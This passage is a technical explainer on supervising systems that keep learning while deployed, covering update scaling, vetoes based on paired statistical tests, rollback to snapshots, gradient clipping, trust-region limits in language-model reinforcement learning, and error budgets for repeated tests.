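# Limiting how much a learning system may change itself while it runs: scaling updates down, vetoing them and restoring saved states

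## How a running system learns, and where a supervisor can intervene

Most machine-learning systems are trained and tested before release, then left unchanged until the next version. Some keep learning while they run, adjusting to the messages, patients or machinery they encounter. This lets them adapt to changing conditions without waiting for engineers to update them, but they can also get worse without anyone having chosen the change. Engineers therefore sometimes add a supervisor, a second procedure that examines the changes the learner proposes. The supervisor can shrink a change, reject it, or restore the whole system to an earlier saved state.

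### A spam filter that keeps learning

A simple email spam filter stores a number for each word, called its weight. The weight is high for words common in spam and negative for words common in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum into a probability that the message is spam. The weights are the filter's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The full list is usually written as θ (theta).

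When a user marks a message as spam, the filter gets a correct answer to compare with its own. A loss function turns the gap into a single number, L(θ), which is larger the more wrong the filter was. The *gradient*, ∇L(θ), gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its gradient lowers the loss, and the *learning rate* η sets how far "a little way" is. The change that the learner proposes is an *update*:

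u = −η∇L(θ)

Suppose the filter gives a message a 20% chance of being spam and the user then marks it as spam. With the most common loss function for such filters, the gradient for each word in the message is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.08 to the weight of every word in the message.

Many learners update along a running average of recent gradients (momentum) rather than the raw gradient, and some also track how much each gradient fluctuates. These records make up the *optimiser state*, which the system carries from one update to the next alongside θ. They complicate supervision because a gradient that the supervisor refused may already have entered the average, where it will affect later updates. In *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics*, Tran (2026) develops checks on parameter changes for plain gradient steps and notes that momentum and adaptive optimisers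 would require accounting for this extra state.

An update that corrects a mistake can still do harm. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes spammers who foil word-based filters by adding common English words to their messages, which the mail program hides or shows unobtrusively. If a user marks such a message as spam, the update above raises the weight of all those words. The loss on that message falls, but the filter becomes more likely to block a colleague's mail. The supervisor can't detect this damage from the message itself, but can detect it by scoring the filter before and after the update on *held-out data*, meaning examples that the learner never learns from. A small fixed set of such examples, reserved for this purpose, is a *probe set*.

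Freezing the filter would avoid the problem, but the filter could not adapt as spam changes. *Drift* is change over time in the environment or data that a system must handle. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) lists drift in the amount of spam, the content of the messages, and what a particular person counts as spam. Some kinds of spam disappear after a fixed period and others return after an interval, according to *Incremental personalized E-mail spam filter using novel TFDCR feature selection* (2019). Forgetting old spam can therefore also make a filter less effective. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) singles out the difficulty of telling true drift from noise. A supervisor faces the same difficulty, because an update that looks strange may come from a user's slip of the finger or from the first example of a new kind of fraud.

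### The supervised loop

The learner, at state θ, proposes an update u. The supervisor then has three possible answers:

- θ becomes θ + αu, with α between 0 and 1 (apply the update, at full or reduced size);
- θ stays as it is (refuse the update);
- θ becomes s, where s is a saved earlier state (go back).

The number α is the *attenuation factor*. In the spam example, α = 0.25 reduces an increase of 0.08 to 0.02. Refusing an update, called a *veto*, is the same as setting α = 0. The procedure that sets α is the *gate*. A saved state is a *snapshot*, and returning to one is a *rollback*. The learner computes its next update from the state the supervisor leaves it in, so each decision also affects later proposals.

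The gate scales an update before it takes effect, often at every update, so the scaling factor must be quick to compute. The factor can depend on a rough measure of trust, such as the size of u compared with recent updates, or whether u raises or lowers the loss on a probe set. A slightly doubtful update can be shrunk slightly, so the gate doesn't need to classify each update as good or bad. Scaling keeps the update's direction, which allows some mathematical guarantees, but a small step in a harmful direction is still harmful.

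A veto also comes before the change, but it requires a gate that compares the *incumbent*, the version now in use, with the *candidate*, the version that the update would produce, against a declared standard. Scoring the candidate alone can mislead, as Ng and Kim showed in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*. They placed a veto over a learner that keeps redesigning the controller of a machine whose motion follows known linear equations. They constructed two controllers, each of which makes disturbances die away if it stays in charge. If the learner alternates between the two at every step, a disturbance grows about a hundredfold every two steps. Ng and Kim's gate therefore checks whether the candidate, combined with the controllers most recently in charge, still makes disturbances shrink. If not, the previous controller stays. In their experiment, the gate let the learner switch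 only about once every 140 steps, and the system remained stable. This check requires a model of the machine and a record of the gate's recent decisions.

To roll a system back, a supervisor needs a snapshot and some reason to believe that it is better than the present state. That reason usually comes from evidence gathered while the changed system was already at work, so part of the harm may already have happened. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, points out that a rollback restores only computational state. It cannot repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper, so the review concludes that such robots need limits on trials before any update goes through. Similarly, rolling back a bad mail filter does not recover the mail it has already deleted.

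A designer may also want to limit the supervisor. One rule, which can be described as *attenuation-only authority*, lets the supervisor choose any α from 0 to 1 and nothing else, so it cannot enlarge an update, reverse it or write its own. A faulty supervisor can then slow or stop the learning, but it cannot, at any one step, move the parameters in a direction that the learner did not propose. The protection is weaker over many steps, because a supervisor that passes updates prompted by some users and blocks those prompted by others can still strongly influence how the filter develops. The rule does not allow rollback, since the jump from θ to s may be large and the learner never proposed it. A designer who wants both has to grant rollback as a separate power.

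### Limiting updates and limiting actions

Much of the engineering literature on supervising learning machines is about limiting their commands rather than their updates to θ. *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisor that engineers add to an existing control system so that it strictly respects constraints. If a robot arm's controller orders a movement that would hit a wall, a filter of this sort substitutes a safe movement and leaves θ unchanged. Ng and Kim's gate instead decides which controller may take charge, then lets that controller's commands through.

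An action filter and a gate on updates cannot replace each other. Behind a filter, the learner may keep adopting worse parameters while the filter catches the resulting bad actions, as long as its model of danger covers them. A gate on updates does not stop a bad command from the controller already in use. The two also interfere with each other. A filter leaves the learning rule unchanged but alters the experience from which the robot learns, and Luo and colleagues warn that a mechanism that rescues failures may hide from the learner the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. They also warn that an updated controller may violate the assumptions under which engineers validated the safety filter. On their account, an update process is safe only if it rechecks the filter as part of admitting an update.

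### Changing in place, or changing a copy

The spam filter described above updates its weights in place when a user marks a message, then applies the new weights to the next message. A gate over such a system has very little time to act, and its mistakes affect the user immediately.

The alternative is to let the learner change a working copy, test the copy, and swap it in if it passes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model Composer this way, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards, and computes new values for all the model's parameters. It then tests the updated model for significant regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In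 a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, without error margins, but they give an idea of how small an improvement a test before deployment may have to detect.

Working on a copy allows time for testing and keeps a rejected candidate away from users, but it delays updates. During the tests, the current model stays in service even though conditions may have changed, and the data it collected grow stale. Jackson and colleagues want a short cycle partly because training is harder when the model learning from the data is no longer the one that produced them. The delay people accept varies widely. In its account of Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, Cursor says it releases new versions several times a day, while most other providers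 do so every few months.

### The two errors of a gate

A gate can make two kinds of error. It can admit an update that fails the declared standard (a *false acceptance*) or refuse one that would have helped (a *missed improvement*). What counts as a false acceptance depends on the standard. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a framework for deciding by statistical test when a system may adopt a change to itself, requires a strict improvement, so accepting a change with no effect is an error. A standard of "no worse than before" would allow that change. A gate that scales updates down can make both errors in part. For small updates, a gate that applies everything at a tenth of its size lets in roughly a tenth of the harm of a bad update and gives up roughly nine tenths of the benefit of a good one.

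A gate can avoid all false acceptances by refusing every update, which Wu and colleagues call trivial. In the spam filter, fixing α at 0 keeps out every bad update but also freezes the filter. It will let through more spam each month as the spammers change their methods, and none of that will appear in a count of false acceptances. A report on a gate therefore has to give the rates of both false acceptances and false rejections, along with how much evidence the gate used. With the evidence fixed, a stricter threshold generally lowers the first rate and raises the second.

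Studies that Luo and colleagues review show that adding a gate to vet updates can make a learner better or worse. In one, a program kept revising the software around a simulated robot's model. Accepting every revision degraded the robot's performance within a few rounds, whereas accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised success on held-out tasks from 51% to 67%. In the other, an artificial pushing task, a gate with a very cautious statistical bound rejected every candidate update, and in separate runs the learner did better with no gate than with either of two gates. Because both tasks were simulated or artificial, the results are little guide to how often a gate helps or hurts on real machines.

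### Origins

The idea of a system that changes itself only with a justification goes back at least to Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). The paper describes a theoretical program that contains a problem solver, a searcher for mathematical proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximise. The program rewrites its code only after proving that doing so now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search for something better. A proven rewrite may replace even the proof searcher, whereas Wu and colleagues keep their evaluator out of the candidate's reach. The machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove, and Gödel's theorem ensures that some true statements have no proof. Medical regulation has been stricter in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Proposed Regulatory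 Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, published in April 2019, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. The learning devices that the agency had cleared by then were typically locked before sale, and a change beyond the original authorisation would probably need a new review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) loosens this by letting a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance, with a protocol for developing, validating and installing them, in a plan that the agency reviews once. MedTech Dive's coverage of the 2024 guidance cited an FDA official as saying that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

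## Scaling an update down

A gate that scales updates needs a rule for choosing the attenuation factor α. The simplest rule, norm clipping, looks only at the size of the update. It sets a maximum length c and shrinks any longer update to that length:

α = min(1, c/‖u‖)

The norm of u, written ‖u‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the update u = (3, 4) has length 5. With c = 1, the gate multiplies it by 0.2 and applies (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. It leaves an update of length 0.5 unchanged.

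In the spam filter, an update that adds 0.08 to the weight of each of n different words has length 0.08 × √n. With c = 0.4, the update from a 25-word message has exactly the maximum length, so the gate applies all of it. If a spammer pads the message to 400 words, the length is 1.6, so the gate applies a quarter of the update and each weight rises by 0.02. This reduces the damage to the weights of ordinary words, but it also reduces the useful correction to the spam words by the same factor.

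Clipping takes very little computation, since the gate only has to compute the update's length. But an update can be good or harmful whatever its length, so several recent designs choose α from something more informative. These designs need more computation or reduce how much the system learns.

### Slowing down in sensitive periods

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, slow the learner when small disturbances grow quickly. They trained a language model with 76.8 million parameters for 5,000 steps and saved snapshots during training. From each snapshot they started pairs of runs on identical data, after randomly altering one run's weights by about one part in 100,000. The runs from step 4,000 stayed close together, but those from step 2,000 separated. After 200 steps, the two models from step 2,000 disagreed about the most likely next token at 35.7%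 of positions and answered 16.2% of benchmark questions differently, although their average losses were still almost equal.

The gate uses a sensitivity score, which estimates at each snapshot how strongly the next steps will amplify a disturbance. Let a be the amount by which the score exceeds a threshold, or zero if it does not. The gate multiplies the learning rate by

α = max(c_min, 1/(1 + γa))

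where γ sets how strongly the gate reacts and c_min is a floor. In the mildest version, the threshold is 0.7, γ is 1 and c_min is 0.5. The highest score in the run was 1.116, which gives a = 0.416 and α ≈ 0.71. Below the threshold, α is 1. The floor means that this gate can never veto an update.

The mild version, which also damps the optimiser's momentum, modestly lowered the average difference between the paired runs' updates, from 0.514 to 0.453, where 0 means identical. A stronger version lowered it to 0.227 and, at the sensitive snapshot, cut disagreement about the next token from 35.7% to 0.83%. Yet the stronger version reduces the learning rate less than the mild one does, with α ≈ 0.87 at the peak. It also caps the length of each step and changes the optimiser's internal averages in several ways, and these additions probably account for most of the improvement.

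The model also learned less, ending with a loss on held-out text of 4.030 instead of 3.919, and each training step took 21% longer. Computing the scores every 500 steps added about 2.8%. A simpler schedule applied the same measures at the snapshots with the largest gradients and did nearly as well, with an average difference of 0.244 and 0.76% disagreement. The sensitivity score had a clearer advantage in reproducing whole generated passages exactly, which it did for 88.3% of prompts, 7.8 percentage points more than the gradient schedule.

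This design would be hard to use on a system that learns from its users. Liu and colleagues compute the scores in an ordinary training run, then repeat the training with the resulting schedule, but a live system has no earlier run on the same data. How close two runs stay is also a narrow measure of success, because runs that learn more slowly will tend to stay closer together whether or not their updates are good.

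### A budget for the whole stream

A limit on each update leaves their total free to grow with the number of updates. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2027), in *PARALLEL*, cap the sum of the factors over a stream of T labelled examples:

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T ≤ ρT

In the main tests, ρ is 0.3, which allows about 302 full updates over a stream of 1,007 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, or twice as many at half size. The updates change only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a language model whose original weights stay frozen.

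For each example, a small neural network called the controller picks a scaling factor of 0, 1 or an intermediate value, which starts at 0.5 and can move between 0.05 and 0.95. The controller's inputs describe how well the model already predicts the correct answer, how certain it is, and what the question contains. The controller cannot pick a factor that would exceed the remaining budget. It learns by trial and error from a reward, which is the improvement on the current example minus penalties for the size of the update and for using up the budget too quickly. Because the reward measures improvement only on the example the model has just learned, an update that fixes one answer and spoils others can still receive a high reward.

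On ARC-Challenge, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% before adaptation, 58.4% after full updates on every example, and 56.9% under the controller. Full updates on a random 30% of the examples gave 54.5%, so much of the gain does not depend on the controller. On another benchmark, OpenBookQA, random selection did slightly better than the controller (54.4% against 54.0%). Raising the budget ρ to 0.5 lowered the controller's ARC-Challenge score to 55.4%, so a larger budget does not always help.

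The gate has to run the model on each example both before and after choosing a scaling factor. Even so, in a single run on 512 examples, gated updating scored 36.3% on the validation set, against 34.4% for full updating after equal computing time, a difference of about six of the 299 questions.

Yoon and colleagues point out that their budget does not limit how far the parameters move. If no full update is longer than ℓ, the updates together can move the parameters by at most ρTℓ, but to guarantee this a designer must also limit step length.

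### A budget for forgetting

When a language model learns new facts, it often loses some that it knew before. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, choose α by measuring this loss directly. Their model, with 7 billion parameters, learns from eight short texts in turn. Each text produces an adapter, and before merging it into the model, the gate tests the result on questions about the earlier texts. The operator chooses one of three measures of forgetting:

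- the fall in the share of these questions that the model answers correctly, with another language model marking the answers;
- the rise in bits per token, −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xₜ), where p(xₜ) is the probability that the model gives to each of the T tokens in its own answer;
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the gate estimates as the average of log₂(p_new(xₜ)/p_old(xₜ)) over text that the edited model writes.

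A rise of 0.08 bits per token means the edited model is typically about 95% as confident in its own tokens as before. This doesn't measure correctness, so a model that becomes confidently wrong can pass. KL divergence is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities, and a correction raises it just as a new mistake does.

If the chosen measure exceeds its budget, the gate searches for the largest factor α between 0.1 and 1 that brings the measure within budget. It tries a factor, moves up or down depending on the result, and repeats, using five evaluations per edit. If no factor in this range is acceptable, it rejects the edit. This search reliably finds the largest acceptable factor only if forgetting increases steadily with α.

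Hoy and Celik ran each setting 12 times. The gate does not act on the first of the eight edits, which leaves 84 decisions per setting:

| Measure and budget | Applied in full | Scaled down | Rejected | Change in summed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop, 10% | 51 | 33 | 0 | +0.330 |
| Accuracy drop, 7% | 43 | 41 | 0 | +0.397 |
| Bits per token, 0.08 | 34 | 50 | 0 | +0.216 |
| Bits per token, 0.06 | 23 | 59 | 2 | +0.147 |
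| KL divergence, 0.7 | 60 | 15 | 9 | +0.154 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 | 42 | 25 | 17 | −0.201 |

The last column shows the change in accuracy on each text's questions between the unedited model and the model after all eight edits, summed over the texts. The best result, +0.397, is therefore an average gain of about 5 percentage points per text. Tightening the KL budget from 0.7 to 0.5 nearly doubled the rejections and left the model less accurate than the unedited one.

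These differences are uncertain. If the eight results are independent, the standard errors of the final accuracies combine to roughly 0.2 per total, so the ranking of the gates could easily change in a repeat. Hoy and Celik also base their main comparison on the better of two evaluations for each measure. They report no run without a gate, so we can't tell from the experiment how much forgetting the gates prevented. The results do suggest that total drift is a poor proxy for accuracy. In the best run for each measure, the final KL divergence from the unedited model was similar (between 1.35 and 1.56 bits per token), while the gains ranged from 0.154 to 0.397.

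### Limits on how far behaviour moves

Reinforcement learning trains a system on rewards for its own actions. The system's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, an action is usually the next token. The learner uses actions that an older policy produced to estimate which changes would raise the reward, and these estimates become less reliable the more the new policy differs from the old one.

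Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) applies an attenuation factor to the behaviour itself. The new policy is a mixture, (1 − α) times the old policy plus α times the proposed one. If the old policy chooses an action 20% of the time and the proposal would choose it 80% of the time, α = 0.1 gives 26%. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which instead looks for the largest estimated improvement within a fixed divergence from the old policy. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, set out the inequality behind it, which has the form

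actual improvement ≥ estimated improvement − C × D²

D is the largest share of probability that the update moves from some actions to others in any one situation, measured as total variation distance. For small changes in a good direction, the estimated improvement grows roughly in proportion to D, while the penalty is C × D², so a small enough step must help. Suppose the estimated improvement equals D and C is 10. At D = 0.05 the policy must improve by at least 0.025, but at D = 0.2 it could get worse by up to 0.2.

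For long texts, the inequality guarantees very little. In Qi and colleagues' version for language models, C is 2ξT(T − 1), where T is the maximum number of tokens and ξ is the largest possible reward. With 1,000 tokens, a largest reward of 1 and D = 0.01, the penalty is about 200, although the reward cannot change by more than 2. They also derive a bound from the average divergence, which works better for long texts, but its penalty is still 40 if every token's distribution moves by 0.01. The support for divergence limits in language models therefore has to come from experiments.

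Most of these experiments compare the limits with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method. PPO checks only the token the model produced. When the ratio of its new to its old probability leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops that token from pushing the policy further away. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that this does not strictly bound the ratio or enforce a definite limit on divergence. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so PPO blocks it, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of about 0.81 and passes, although 19% has moved.

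Their alternative blocks a token's contribution only if the divergence is already over the limit and the contribution would increase it. To save memory, it can estimate the divergence from the change in the sampled token's probability alone, with negligible overhead. They tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve. Training without a limit eventually collapsed, despite a very low learning rate, whereas training with the new limit reached nearly perfect scores. Blocking only the updates that had cut a token's probability by 0.5 or more after a poorly rewarded answer was enough to prevent the collapse, and these made up at most 0.5% of all updates. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed.

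The same experiments show that the choice of reference matters. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. When Qi and colleagues measured divergence from probabilities the training software had recomputed, instead of those used to generate the text, a previously stable run collapsed. A gate on a live system should likewise compare a candidate with the current version as it actually runs.

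*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) shrinks an excessive change instead of blocking it. If the KL divergence between the old and proposed token distributions exceeds a limit, the method moves the log-probabilities only a fraction 1/(1 + η) of the way from the old values to the proposed ones, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It computes η separately for each position in the text so that the result just meets the limit. To keep the extra computation modest, it keeps only the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 10 out of a vocabulary of about 150,000.

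With a common variant of PPO, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on held-out mathematics problems from 64.0% to 69.1%. Most gains across methods were between 3 and 10 percentage points, though in one case success on the training problems fell slightly, from 44.4% to 43.1%. A tighter limit slowed learning but didn't change the final score, while a looser one lowered it.

The limit in TROLL applies to the corrected probabilities used in training. The model's own output can still exceed it, so Becker and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the output back. An operator who needs a firm limit would have to measure the candidate directly before release. The limit also moves with the policy after each round, so a series of permitted changes can still add up to a large one. Both studies tested the model on the kind of task it was learning, so their scores don't show what happened to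 its other abilities.

### What scaling guarantees

A gate that multiplies every component of an update u by the same factor between 0 and 1 can shorten the update without changing its direction. The resulting parameters therefore lie on the straight line from the current parameters θ to θ + u. Whether a point partway along is safe depends on how the system's performance changes along that line.

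Let f be a *protected loss*, one that the operator wants to keep low, such as the spam filter's loss on ordinary mail. For a small step, f changes by about α∇f(θ)·u, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Scaling the update down makes this change smaller but cannot reverse its sign.

There is a stronger guarantee when f is *convex*, meaning that its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. In that case

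f(θ + αu) ≤ (1 − α)f(θ) + αf(θ + u)

If a convex protected loss is 1 now and would be 3 after the full update, applying a quarter of the update gives a loss of at most 1.5. If the full update would not raise the loss, applying part of it won't either. The simple spam filter has a convex loss, so both limits hold for every update.

In neural networks, an update that lowers the loss when applied in full is generally not guaranteed to lower it when scaled down. Suppose the protected loss is 1 before the update, 2 halfway through it and 0.5 at the end. If a gate tested the full update and then applied half of it as a precaution, the loss would double. The gate should therefore test the system at the scaling factor it will apply, as STABLE does when it searches for α.

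Even scaling an update to zero (α = 0) does not stop the version already in use from taking bad actions, so a robot, vehicle or decision service also needs a separately verified fallback, as Tran points out.

### Separate factors for separate parameters

Some gates scale each parameter's change by its own factor, for example by clipping every entry of u to a fixed range. This can turn a harmless update into a harmful one, even though no entry grows or changes sign.

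If u = (1, −1) and a protected loss has gradient (1, 1.2), then to a first approximation the full update changes the loss by 1 × 1 − 1 × 1.2 = −0.2. The second change lowers the loss by more than the first raises it. If the gate halves only the second change, the loss rises by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Halving both changes would lower it by 0.1.

Separate factors also give the supervisor much more influence, because it can choose any state in a box with θ and θ + u at opposite corners, rather than only states on the line between them. A rule meant to limit the supervisor to attenuation should therefore say whether it must use one factor for the entire update. The stronger versions of Liu and colleagues' gate would not meet that requirement, because they add the same amount to the number by which the optimiser divides each entry, which shrinks entries with small divisors more than those with large ones.

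### Clipping examples one at a time

A learner often averages the gradients from several examples before making an update. Clipping that average preserves its direction, but if the gate clips each example's gradient before averaging, the direction can reverse.

Suppose that for one parameter, 90% of examples have a gradient of −1 and 10% have a gradient of +10. The average is −0.9 + 1.0 = +0.1, so the learner should lower the parameter slightly. After clipping each gradient to a size of at most 1, the average is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the learner raises the parameter, and by a much larger amount. Clipping is useful if the large gradients come from mislabelled examples, but if they come from a rare and serious kind of fraud, the system learns to neglect it. The gate can't distinguish these cases from gradient size alone. PPO's rule for blocking individual tokens can distort an update in a similar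 way, because it removes some contributions and leaves the others.

Clipping the whole update does not avoid this problem when each update comes from one example, as in the spam filter. Each step keeps its direction, but over many steps the filter still follows the average of the clipped gradients, which is −0.8. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) analyses the general case, where all we know about the random variation in the gradients is a bound on its variance. Clipped training may then reach only a region around a point where the true average gradient is zero, and this region shrinks as the clipping threshold rises.

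A high enough threshold eventually eliminates the bias if the variation never exceeds a fixed size. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) likewise says that exact convergence at a fixed threshold needs more than bounded variance, and assumes uniformly bounded noise. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) instead gives each successive example in a batch a higher threshold. The method multiplies each example's gradient by min(1, threshold/gradient size), as in ordinary norm clipping, and the paper proves that training converges under its assumptions. The operator of a live gate rarely knows a limit on how unusual the next example can be, so they should at least record which kinds of examples the gate clips most often.

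### Optimisers that undo the scaling

Where the gate applies the factor also matters. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Its step is

−η m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a gate multiplies every gradient by 0.1, m becomes a tenth as large and v a hundredth. The square root of v is then a tenth as large too, so the factor cancels. With a steady gradient of 0.5, the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1. After scaling, it is 0.05/0.05 = 1, and the parameter moves just as far as before. Liu and colleagues describe this property in explaining why they don't measure sensitivity from the raw averages.

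The cancellation takes time. In Liu and colleagues' smaller model, m mostly reflects about the last ten gradients, whereas v reflects about the last thousand. When the scaling begins, m shrinks quickly, so the steps become shorter. The steps then return to their former length as v catches up. An engineer who checked the gate only during the first hundred steps would conclude that it worked.

To limit how much the parameters change, the gate has to act on the step that Adam produces. PARALLEL does this by scaling the learning rate, and Liu and colleagues' stronger versions also cap the length of Adam's step relative to the weights. The full gradient still enters Adam's averages when the step is scaled down. This happens in PARALLEL at a factor of 0.05, but not at 0, because PARALLEL then skips the optimiser step.

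## Testing an update before accepting it

Vetoing is an all-or-nothing decision, so it requires stronger evidence than scaling does. The usual method is to run the current and updated systems on the same fresh held-out examples, which played no part in choosing the update. The update passes only if a system no better than the current one would be very unlikely to do as well.

### Counting the disagreements

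Suppose the gate tests two versions of the spam filter on 1,000 newly labelled emails:

| | Incumbent right | Incumbent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | 892 | 24 |
| Candidate wrong | 8 | 76 |

The current filter classifies 900 emails correctly and the updated filter 916. If each had been tested on a different set of 1,000 emails, this gap would be weak evidence that the update helped. One set might have been harder than the other, and even if the sets were equally hard, two equally accurate filters would show a gap at least this large in the updated filter's favour about one time in ten.

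Using the same emails removes the differences in difficulty. The two versions do equally well on 968 of them, so the evidence lies in the 32 that only one version gets right. If the candidate is no better, each of these is no more likely to favour it than a coin toss. A fair coin gives at least 24 heads in 32 tosses with probability 0.0035. In general, if only the candidate is right on W examples and only the incumbent is right on L, the *p-value* is

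p = probability of at least W heads in W + L fair tosses

The gate accepts the candidate if p is no higher than a level chosen in advance, such as 0.05.

In 1947, the statistician McNemar proposed comparing paired results by looking at the cases where they disagree. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact one-sided version above to check whether compressing a language model has damaged it. In its example, two models each answer about half the questions correctly and differ on about 10% of them. Treating the two scores as independent would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so an unpaired test would need roughly five times as many questions to be as precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" because it needs no extra examples.

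Pairing helps less when the two models are less alike. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analyzes a programming benchmark with 164 questions. For a typical pair of language models, the smallest gap that would count as significant is 11 percentage points without pairing and 8 with it. Averaging several answers to each question reduces that gap to between 2 and 4 points, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Most updates change only a few of a system's answers, so pairing will probably help a gate more than it helps in Wang's typical comparison.

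The small number of disagreements limits how strong the evidence can be. In a worked example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 tasks and breaks one. The test uses only those nine tasks and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.02. Even if the method had fixed all nine, p would be 0.002. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping examples on which the models are unlikely to differ, which let them nearly halve one large benchmark while keeping most of the disagreements. A gate can save time in the same way, provided the examples are chosen before the candidate is scored on them.

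Robots need a different kind of pairing because chance affects each attempt at a task. In *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026), simulated robots with missing or degraded sensors adjust how they process their readings. The supervisor compares the current and changed versions in short simulations that use the same random numbers, so both face the same chance events. It accepts the change only if the score rises by a set margin. When Alqithami removed parts of the method in turn, the results showed that this pairing was important for its gains in mapping tasks. A physical robot can't replay the same gust of wind for both versions, so much of this advantage depends on having a simulator.

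To keep out useless updates, the gate has to require evidence of improvement. Kübler and colleagues instead look for evidence that a model has become worse. A gate that accepted every candidate not shown to be worse would accept almost any update when the sample is small, because ten emails are rarely enough to show harm.

### Accepting only on a lower bound

Many systems receive a graded reward rather than a simple right or wrong. For these, the gate can estimate the candidate's average reward and subtract a margin for uncertainty. The result is a *lower confidence bound*, a number that the true average exceeds with a stated probability, such as 95%. If the estimate is 0.70 and the margin is 0.15, the bound is 0.55, and a gate that requires 0.60 rejects the candidate. Four times as much data would roughly halve the margin and raise the bound to about 0.625, which passes.

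*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a reinforcement-learning method that tests a new policy before accepting it. The user sets a minimum performance and a permitted error probability δ. The algorithm returns a new policy only if the lower bound on its performance meets that minimum. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

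The algorithm can test the candidate without letting it act, by reweighting records of what earlier policies did. For every action in a recorded run, it divides the probability that the candidate would have taken that action by the probability under the policy that took it, then multiplies these ratios together. If a run has three actions and the candidate was twice as likely to take each one, the run counts eight times. This spares users a trial of an unproven policy, but a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The algorithm also lacks the advantages of a paired comparison because it compares the candidate with a fixed floor, which Thomas and colleagues set to an estimate of the initial policy's performance.

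The algorithm reserves a fifth of the records for finding a candidate policy and the rest for testing it. If it tested two policies on the same records and returned either one that passed, an error in either test could produce a wrong result. The error probability could then reach 2δ, where δ is the limit for a single test. Searching over thousands of policies this way would make an error far more likely.

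In Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, the most cautious bound needed 900 recorded runs to approve an improvement. A more careful search for the candidate policy cut this to 400. Bounds based on resampling the data could approve an improvement after as few as 50 runs, but their error guarantee is only approximate. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car, against a permitted 5%, and never in a small grid world or a marketing simulation based on a company's data. Error rates this far below the limit suggest that the tests required more evidence than these problems needed.

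The method can run repeatedly, but the paper mistakenly bounded the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds at 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to kδ, up to a maximum of 1. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 1 at 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

### An error budget for repeated tests

A system that keeps learning may propose hundreds of updates. If 20 of them have no effect, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test anyway, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

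The remedy is an *error budget*, a limit δ on the total probability of false acceptance over the whole sequence of tests. The gate divides δ among the tests. By convention, the share of test number k is written α_k, though it has nothing to do with the attenuation factor. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the gate keeps to the budget if

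α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

If the number of tests has no limit, the shares must shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. One suitable schedule is

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)]

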